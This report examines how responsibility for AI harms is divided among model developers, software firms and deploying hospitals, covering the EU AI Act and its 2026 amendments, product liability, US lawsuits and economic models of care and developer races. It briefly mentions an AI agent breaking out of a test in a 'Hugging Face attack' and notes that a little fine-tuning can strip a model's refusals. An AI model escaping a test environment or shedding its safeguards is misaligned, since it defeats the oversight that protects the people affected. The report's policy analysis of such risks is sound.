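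### Audits of hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and post a summary of it. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit summaries and 13 of the notices that employers must also give to applicants.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers the one they have. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell these cases apart. The required audit only compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, so an employer could pass without knowing whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

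### Companies that build on other people's models

Deployers often rely on checks by the implementer, which for the triage tool is the medical software firm. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people at such firms, who build products on pre-trained models (models that someone else has already trained). They interviewed 18 people, surveyed 86 others and compared the answers with 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents.

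| Problem | Interviewees who raised it, of 18 | Average importance in the survey, out of 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unintended use or too much reliance on the software | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Faults in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
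| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |

An incident could belong to more than one row. Survey respondents gave the least importance to unintended use and over-reliance, which featured in nearly a third of incidents. They worried most about the data used to adapt the model, which came up in few incident reports. That worry may still be justified, because members of the public who report an incident can rarely see the data behind it. But the mismatch suggests that implementers think more about the parts they work on than about what happens when customers use the system.

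Fourteen of the 18 interviewees tested their models for safety, but their methods varied widely. Some picked a few questions at random and read the answers. Others combined automatic scoring with human review or used records from real customers. Only five described looking up information about a model's risks before they chose it, and eight trusted the supplier to have followed good practice, often because of the supplier's reputation. In the survey, collecting users' feedback about safety was the least common practice, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it.

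Poor documentation and a lack of staff tied as the most common difficulties. Records of safety tests on models and datasets were often incomplete or missing. One interviewee said the published benchmarks often had little to do with the project's task. Another said there was no measure for deciding whether a model was safe enough. The software firm, for example, could receive a good score on medical exam questions but no information about how the model handles abbreviations.

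The study is small and relies on participants' descriptions of their own work. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users to get 13 of their interviews, so people interested in safety may have been more likely to take part. Most interviewees worked with language software, and they may not have built any of the systems in the incident database. The results are better evidence of what kinds of gaps exist than of how common each is.

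### Knowledge lost between companies

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh introduced the term "accountability horizon" in 2023 for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation can't see. A hospital, for example, can see its software firm and perhaps the AI company behind it, but probably not who supplied or labelled the training data.

Public sources give deployers only a limited view of an AI system's supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations, but it missed private deals. A hospital that wanted to know every company behind its triage tool would have to ask its supplier, who may not know either. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* explains that faults are even harder to trace when one model was trained on another's output, because the text may not show where it came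 from.

| What the hospital needs to know | Who knows it | Why the hospital may not hear | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and version the tool uses | The software firm | The firm treats its choice of supplier as confidential | Make disclosure a condition of purchase |
| Whether the training data covered similar patients | The AI company, at least partly | Trade secrecy, or poor records | Test on its own patients |
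| How the tool shortens or rewrites notes | The software firm | The firm sees this as part of its product's value | Ask to see examples, and test long notes |
| When the model or its instructions change | The company that makes the change | Nobody has promised to tell the hospital | Require notice, and repeat a fixed test |
| Failures at other hospitals | The software firm and its other customers | Contracts and fear of bad publicity | Share results with other hospitals |

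Trade secrecy is a valid reason to withhold some of this, since a competitor could benefit from the firm's instructions to the model or the AI company's list of data sources. But much of what the hospital needs, such as the date of a model change, a list of known failures and the results for elderly patients, would be little help in building a rival product.

Silent updates are especially hard to notice because the nurse's screen looks the same after the AI company adjusts a filter or the software firm rewrites its instructions. The hospital could keep 200 made-up notes and run them through the tool every night. A language model's output may vary a little from run to run, so the hospital first has to learn how many levels normally change. If two usually change and one morning 15 do, someone should call the software firm.

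*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that institutions treat each update as a formal change, with tests agreed in advance, a recorded approval and the ability to return to the old version. If the AI company has withdrawn the old model, the hospital can't go back to it and must either accept the new one or turn the tool off.

Changing suppliers may not be easy either. Software built around the quirks of one model can be costly to move to another, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, though large customers can have considerable influence over their suppliers. A single hospital is unlikely to get special terms from a frontier company, but a group of 50 hospitals that buy together might at least get advance notice of changes from the software firm.

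### Carelessness, missing information and lack of skill

A missing test doesn't by itself show that a deployer was careless. A hospital may have lacked the information for the test, lacked people who could run it, or had both and not bothered. These cases call for different remedies. The first hospital needs information from its supplier and the second needs qualified staff, while a warning letter may be enough for the third.

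A hospital can test an AI system on past records without any secret information from the AI company. A large hospital with its own analysts therefore can't blame trade secrecy for skipping that test, though it could reasonably blame secrecy if an unannounced update caused harm the next day.

Testing is harder for small hospitals. One that sees five patients of the highest urgency each month would need 20 months to collect 100 such cases. It could pool records with similar hospitals or rely on a test done elsewhere, provided that the patients and the version of the tool were close enough to its own. If it can do neither, buying the tool may be careless, because the hospital knows it can't check how well the tool works.

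The hospital surveys suggest that resources matter. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test for accuracy and bias if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger groups or had developed their own models. Hospitals that had developed models probably already employed people who knew how to run a test. Carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern, but it can't be ruled out, because the surveys don't show which hospitals could have tested and chose not to.

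Gao and colleagues found signs of all three explanations among implementers. Missing documentation is a lack of information, and one interviewee's company had no safety specialist, which is a lack of skill. Another interviewee mentioned using disclaimers to avoid responsibility for safety failures, which is closer to carelessness, since a disclaimer doesn't make the software safer. Rules also varied with company size. One company had to encrypt its datasets before moving them, while a small team relied on a spoken agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

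## How the law divides responsibility

The law can treat a hospital that never checked its triage tool differently from one that couldn't get the information to check it, even though an injured patient may see no difference. Regulators set duties before any harm occurs, such as tests, records and staff training, and can fine organisations that neglect them. Courts decide afterwards who must compensate the people who were hurt. The European Union has detailed rules on both duties and compensation. The United States has no comparable federal statute on AI, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so responsibility there depends mostly on state laws and ordinary lawsuits.

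Lawmakers usually try to give responsibility to whoever knows about a risk and can control it. Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, cited in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In the triage example, no party has both for the whole tool.

### Research and unreleased models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts AI developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Both exemptions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The second exemption covers research aimed at a product, according to *Recital 25*, a part of the Act's explanatory preamble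 reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The university group can therefore develop its method outside the Act, and so can a company that plans to sell the result.

The group also normally stays outside the Act when it publishes. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and most universities that post their code aren't doing so commercially. If members of the group later start a company and sell a triage tool under its name, the company becomes a provider with all of a provider's duties.

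The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the software firm lets nurses use an unfinished version on real patients, it can't rely on the exemption for that trial. A laboratory that uses an ordinary commercial AI product in its experiments also remains subject to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Researchers who are exempt from the Act can still face a claim under national law if their carelessness injures someone.

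The law is less clear when a company uses a model only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act often covers such use. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so giving an unreleased system to employees in Paris could count. A system would be exempt if it were built and used solely for scientific research, but not if it also helped the legal or personnel department.

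A company could reasonably object that its internal use is still development. It could also point out that the Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service, but for a general-purpose model mentions only placing the model on the market. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. He works for Apollo Research, which could get more work if regulators adopted his reading.

The answer could matter a great deal, since a model may be used internally for months before its release, as GPT-4 was for six. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is clearer on this point, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models. OpenAI could probably have described the test that led to the Hugging Face attack as exempt development work under the EU Act, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the damage.

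### Duties for the triage tool

The Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The triage tool probably qualifies both ways, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage and software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device.

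| Party | Position under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| University group | Usually exempt | None for its research and publications |
| AI company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell firms that build on it about its abilities and limits |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the tool, make human oversight possible, complete an assessment before sale, and monitor the tool afterwards |
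| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

The AI company has further duties if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its general abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold discussed in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The company must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties cover the model in general, so the AI company doesn't have to check whether the triage tool recognises a heart attack unless it also becomes the tool's provider.

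That job belongs to the software firm, which can't do it well without information from the AI company. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that the 2026 amendments added AI models to what the agreement must cover. Someone who publishes tools under a free and open-source licence doesn't need an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a company that lets everyone download such a model still needs an agreement.

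The amendments come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also made breaches of the agreement rule punishable by fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-sized ones. A small software firm still has little bargaining power over a frontier company, but it can now point out that both could be fined if they fail to agree on what the smaller firm needs.

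The hospital's duties are narrower and mostly limited to what it controls. For example, it must make sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls those data. A public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must also assess, before using the tool, how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

Two changes in the Omnibus affect the hospital directly. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support this understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This removes one legal obstacle to comparing the tool's mistakes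 between groups, but doesn't require the hospital to compare them.

The European Commission supervises the AI company's general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise the software firm and the hospital. If the tool starts to underrate chest pain after an update, a national authority may need the Commission's help to find out what changed in the model.

### When a hospital becomes the provider

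A deployer can take on a provider's duties without ever selling anything. Under Article 25, this happens in three situations:

- The hospital puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose.
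- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

Choosing an alert level within a range that the software firm has already assessed would probably not count as a substantial modification. Retraining the tool on the hospital's own notes might count, and letting the tool reorder the waiting list by itself might too, if the firm had sold it only to show nurses a suggested level. The hospital could make that last change in an afternoon, and the person who changes the setting may not know that it has legal consequences.

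Once the hospital becomes the provider, the software firm no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate. Since the Omnibus, the Act specifies that this cooperation can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. Hospitals have trouble getting much the same things when they are ordinary customers.

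However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose the hospital never buys the triage tool, and a department head asks nurses to paste their notes into a general-purpose chatbot instead. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. If the chatbot's terms clearly prohibited high-risk uses, the hospital must meet all of a provider's duties without any right to the chatbot company's documentation.

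This is fair to the chatbot company, which couldn't prepare for a use it had forbidden. It also gives the hospital a strong legal reason to stop. But if the hospital carries on, it has a duty to test the system without the knowledge to do so. This article doesn't require the company to share that knowledge, so patients would depend on a regulator noticing the problem.

A separate rule decides when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle this, and describes a test under which they become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24. Training an existing model further on a few hundred thousand intake notes would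 use a tiny fraction of this, so neither the software firm nor the hospital is likely to reach it.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing for safety. A small amount of extra training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Whoever does this training might have changed the model's behaviour more than anyone else since its release, yet would not become its provider under this test.

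### Who assesses a high-risk system

A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses the system itself rather than having an outsider do it.

| Type of high-risk system | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an approved outside body |
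| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often an approved outside body |

The approved outside organisations are called notified bodies. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, the Commission can also extend their role to more of the uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

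In a self-assessment, the provider checks that its own quality-management system and technical documents meet the requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. This is first-party testing with legal consequences, because the provider must leave records that a regulator can inspect later. Nobody independent needs to repeat any test before the first sale. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore sell it in the EU on its own assessment, while an employer that uses the tool in New York City may need an independent bias audit. The New York audit is more independent but covers far fewer subjects than the European assessment.

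The Omnibus settled which assessment procedure applies to the triage tool. A system that is both a listed use and a medical device now follows the procedure in the medical-device rules. Those rules usually require a notified body to assess software that informs treatment, so an outsider would probably review the tool before it reached any hospital. The notified body charges the software firm a fee, and the firm can often choose which body to use. Critics compared this arrangement with credit ratings, although public authorities approve and monitor notified bodies.

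If the AI company replaces its model and the change affects whether the tool meets the requirements, the software firm may need a new assessment. It can avoid some repeat work by describing planned changes in the first assessment. Its written agreement with the AI company should require notice of updates, because the firm can't plan for changes it doesn't know about.

General-purpose models have no equivalent assessment by a notified body. The closest thing is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to help show that they meet their duties. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks as well as doing their own tests. A company can, however, skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the model is at least about as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. It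 can also go ahead without outsiders if it started looking early and couldn't find anyone suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The first exception lets companies rely on an earlier model's assessment, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. This creates the same risk of repeating a mistake from the earlier assessment. Pistillo notes that the signatories also agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The outside evaluator has no veto over that judgement under the Code.

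### The dates that moved

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, days before the deadline. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
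| High-risk systems in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one official AI test scheme, or "sandbox", in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. For now, the AI company therefore has more duties under the Act than the software firm or the hospital, even though both of those are closer to the patients. Medical-device law still applies to the tool.

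The triage tool belongs in the first two rows. The amended text doesn't specify which date applies to a system that is high-risk for both reasons, so the software firm would be wise to prepare for December 2027. The details could change again, because the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which of the Act's requirements it can limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

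If the firm puts the tool on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Few products built on a language model stay the same for years, but it isn't obvious whether replacing the model with a newer one counts as a significant change in the tool's design.

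### Compensation in the EU

The AI Act doesn't give the heart-attack patient's family a right to compensation, but they could seek it under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the older directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one clearly does, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

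Product liability is strict, so the family doesn't have to prove carelessness. They have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect harmed the man. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong urgency level may not prove a defect, because people don't expect a triage tool to be perfect. The family would have a better case if the tool often underrated chest pain or performed worse than the firm had claimed.

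A family would normally find this very hard to prove, since the companies have the evidence. Under the directive, if the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help the family win. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

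The family could sue several parties:

- The software firm is the manufacturer of the tool.
- The AI company is the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if the model itself was defective and made the tool defective.
- An importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU can be liable if the manufacturer is outside it. A distributor may be liable if it can't identify any of these.
- Anyone who substantially modifies the tool outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer too. This could include the hospital.

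The university group is unlikely to be among the parties the directive holds liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its preamble says that information, including mere source code, is not a product. If the software firm builds the group's free code into its tool and the code is faulty, the firm is liable for the harm the fault causes.

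If the software firm and the AI company are both liable, the family can recover the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €500,000 and the software firm pays all of it. The firm can then claim a share from the AI company under national law, unless their contract rules this out. If a court assigned 60% of the loss to the firm and 40% to the AI company, the firm would recover €200,000. The directive specifically allows a small or very small software maker to agree with the manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't claim against it. This could protect a start-up that supplies a small part of the tool, but a frontier company would be too large to qualify.

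A component maker isn't liable if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. In the earlier example, the software firm shortened long notes and the line about chest pain disappeared. The AI company would have a good defence, because its model worked correctly on what it received. The family could still recover compensation from the software firm, and would need to show only that the whole tool was unsafe, not which engineer or test was to blame. Strict liability therefore largely solves the problem of many hands for this kind of harm.

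Strict liability does not extend to an ordinary deployer. To recover damages from the hospital, the family would usually have to prove carelessness under national law, for instance by showing that the hospital ignored a sudden rise in the number of levels that nurses overruled. Kierans and colleagues write that the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in early 2025.

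The AI Act applies directly, but each country has to turn a directive into national law, and the deadline for this one was also 9 December 2026. A family can't normally rely on a directive alone against a private company, so if its country is late, it may be in a weaker position than a family with the same complaint about the same tool in a country that met the deadline.

### Lawsuits and state laws in the United States

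An injured patient in the United States would usually sue under state law. The patient could claim that a company or hospital was negligent, or that the tool was a defective product. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so negligence may be the safer claim against a software company.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and following common practice does not always count as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court held the owner responsible because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a hospital that never tested its triage tool couldn't defend itself just by showing that many other hospitals don't test theirs. The argument may be weaker for a doctor's clinical decisions, where courts have traditionally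 given more weight to professional custom.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, can already have legal force because a court may use them to decide what was reasonable. This is plausible, but the argument relies on older cases about other technologies. If a standard only recommends monitoring, the parties can also easily dispute how much monitoring was enough.

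California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers everyone from the AI company to the hospital. It doesn't in itself make any of them liable, and it leaves other defences in place. The hospital can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the error or that someone else was more at fault.

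Other state laws deal with frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One patient's two-hour wait is far below that threshold, and neither law lets a patient sue a developer for violating it.

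Californian legislators have also tried to regulate the people who check AI. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and helped certified developers defend themselves against some injury claims. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither became law that year. A register would make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but wouldn't ensure that their audits were good. Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

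### Three decisions on who is responsible

Courts have decided few cases about dividing responsibility for an AI system. The three best-known disputes involved a manufacturer and a driver, a software supplier and its customers, and a company that used a chatbot.

**Benavides v. Tesla.** In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked down for a phone he had dropped, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

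McGee controlled the car and admitted that he had not been paying attention, but the jury still found Tesla partly responsible for how people used its system. Under Florida's rules, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, whereas a manufacturer in the same position under the EU directive could have to pay all of it and then try to recover part from the driver. The percentages that a jury chooses matter much more in Florida, because victims bear the loss if the party with the larger share can't pay.

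**Mobley v. Workday.** Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected each time. He claims that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

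These rulings were preliminary, and neither established that the software discriminates. They still matter to suppliers because the judge looked at what the software did rather than who had signed the contract with the applicant. If the argument succeeds, a supplier and an employer could both be liable for the same rejection. Otherwise, an employer with no access to the software's workings might be solely liable for bias it couldn't detect.

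**Moffatt v. Air Canada.** A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

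The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning is easy to apply to other cases. Air Canada could have tested the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the company that built the chatbot should share the loss, so the case doesn't show how a deployer and its supplier should divide such a loss.

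### Where knowledge and control don't match

Liability in the Tesla and Air Canada cases depended partly on who controlled the system. That principle is harder to apply when the party in control lacks the knowledge to use that control well, as with the hospital that turns a chatbot into a triage tool.

A silent update creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI company adjusts its model, the triage tool gets worse at recognising infections in elderly patients, and the hospital's nightly test doesn't include any such patients. The hospital could have switched the tool off but had no reason to. The software firm didn't know about the change. The AI company did, but it didn't know that its model was sorting elderly patients in an emergency department. Each might persuade an American jury that it had taken reasonable care, and the patient could then receive nothing. Under the EU directive, the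 software firm would probably have to pay if the tool was defective, even though it didn't know about the change.

That may seem unfair to the firm, but otherwise the patient, who had neither knowledge nor control, would bear the loss. The firm can insure itself, demand notice of updates and claim against the AI company. The principle therefore works better for dividing the loss among the companies afterwards than for deciding whether the patient is compensated.

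The directive's strict liability covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't by itself compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant such as Mobley would have to use other laws. Under those laws, the claimant may again have to find out which organisation did what.

Agents make harm harder to foresee because they may reach the user's goal in a way nobody expected. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the law doesn't hold people absolutely responsible for their human agents or their machines. Responsibility usually depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. AB 316 prevents a company from blaming the agent, but the company can still argue that no reasonable person would have predicted what the agent did. This argument should get weaker as incidents accumulate. After the Hugging Face attack, a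 company could hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent breaking out of a test. The paper would leave primary responsibility with the regulated user, but its research project received money from Microsoft, which sells AI systems.

In other cases, two parties are liable for the same harm. Suppose the tool underrates chest pain because of a defect, and the hospital notices that nurses are correcting it unusually often but does nothing for a month. The software firm is liable for the defect and the hospital for its carelessness. Under the EU directive, the hospital's contribution doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient. The patient receives compensation only once, and the firm and the hospital then argue over how much each should pay.

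Either the hospital or the firm could have prevented the harm, so there is nothing wrong in principle with holding both liable. Doing so also protects the patient if one of them is bankrupt or hard to sue. But the dispute over how much each owes may be slow and expensive, and it will depend on records of who knew about the problem and when. The hospital would need its log of overruled levels, and the firm would need proof of what it told the hospital about the tool's known failures.

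## Whether those who deploy have reason to be careful enough

The rules on who pays for a patient's injury also affect how hard the software firm and the hospital try to prevent it. Economists call this effort "care", meaning anything a party spends to make harm less likely. A company has a strong reason to take care if it would otherwise pay for the harm itself. But other people usually bear part of the harm, and a careful company may lose business to a faster one.

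### Two parties and one accident

Economists have studied accidents in roughly this way since the 1970s. They look for the lowest total cost, which is what both parties spend on care plus the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability).

Suppose a serious mistake by the triage tool would cause a loss of 100, and the chance of one is 10 per cent if nobody takes care. The software firm can spend 2 on testing the finished tool, and the hospital can spend 2 on a trial with its own patients. Each precaution halves that chance.

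| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| One of them | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The total cost is lowest when both take care. Suppose each pays half of any loss. If the hospital is already running its trial, the firm's tests would reduce the expected loss by another 2.5. The firm would save only half of that, 1.25, and the tests cost 2, so it skips them. The hospital would likewise skip its trial if the firm were testing. But if neither took care, either one could spend 2 to cut its own expected payment from 5 to 2.5. So exactly one of them takes care, and the total cost is 7.

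A hospital and its supplier would each rather leave the precautions to the other, and the hospital often can't see what the supplier has tested. If both have to guess what the other will do, the only stable pattern in which they behave alike is for each to take care 40 per cent of the time. In 36 per cent of cases neither takes care, and the average total cost rises to 8.

Dividing the loss differently doesn't help. The second check is worth its price to a party only if that party bears at least 80 per cent of the loss, and two parties can't both do that. If the firm bears the whole loss, it takes care, but the hospital has nothing at stake and takes none, so the total is 7 again.

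A negligence rule can restore the total of 6.5 because what each party pays depends on whether it was careful. Suppose a court regards spending 2 as reasonable care. If only one party was careful, the careless one pays the whole loss. If both or neither were careful, they split it. When the hospital is careful, the firm pays an average of 3.25 if it tests (2 for the tests and half of the remaining expected loss) and 5 if it doesn't. When the hospital is careless, the firm pays 2 if it tests and an average of 5 if it doesn't. Testing is cheaper for the firm in both cases, and the hospital faces the same choice.

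This works only if the court knows what reasonable care is, can find out who took it, and hears about the harm. Suppose careful parties owe nothing, so that patients bear any harm that remains. Skipping the tests then costs the firm 5 in expected damages if every injured patient wins in court, but only 1.5 if three in ten do. The tests cost 2, so the firm saves money by skipping them when fewer than 40 per cent of injured patients win. A small firm has a similar reason to be careless. If it owns only 30, it can't pay more than that, so a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is also an expected loss of only 1.5. Even a frontier company could be in this position if an accident did more damage than the company was worth.

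The example also assumes that the second check halves the remaining risk, but two checkers often miss the same faults. If the second check reduced the chance of harm only from 5 to 3.5 per cent, it would cost 2 and save 1.5, and one careful party would be better than two.

A company that pays for only part of the harm may also release a product too early. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn a company 10, and an accident would cost 100, of which the company would pay 20. The company gains from the release if the chance of an accident is below 50 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 10 per cent. If engineers reduce the chance from 60 to 30 per cent, the company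 releases the product, and society is worse off than before the improvement. Guest and colleagues still favour safety research, but they want it combined with measures such as licences that let a regulator block a release.

### A race between developers

The accident model does not include competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

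Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins and deploys its AI. The AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

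A team that lowers its safety level slightly improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. It keeps lowering the level until these two effects balance. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, for example, two teams would each choose complete safety, while five teams would each choose 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

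The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

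Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also adds to the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one ahead by 1 chooses complete safety.

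However, extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

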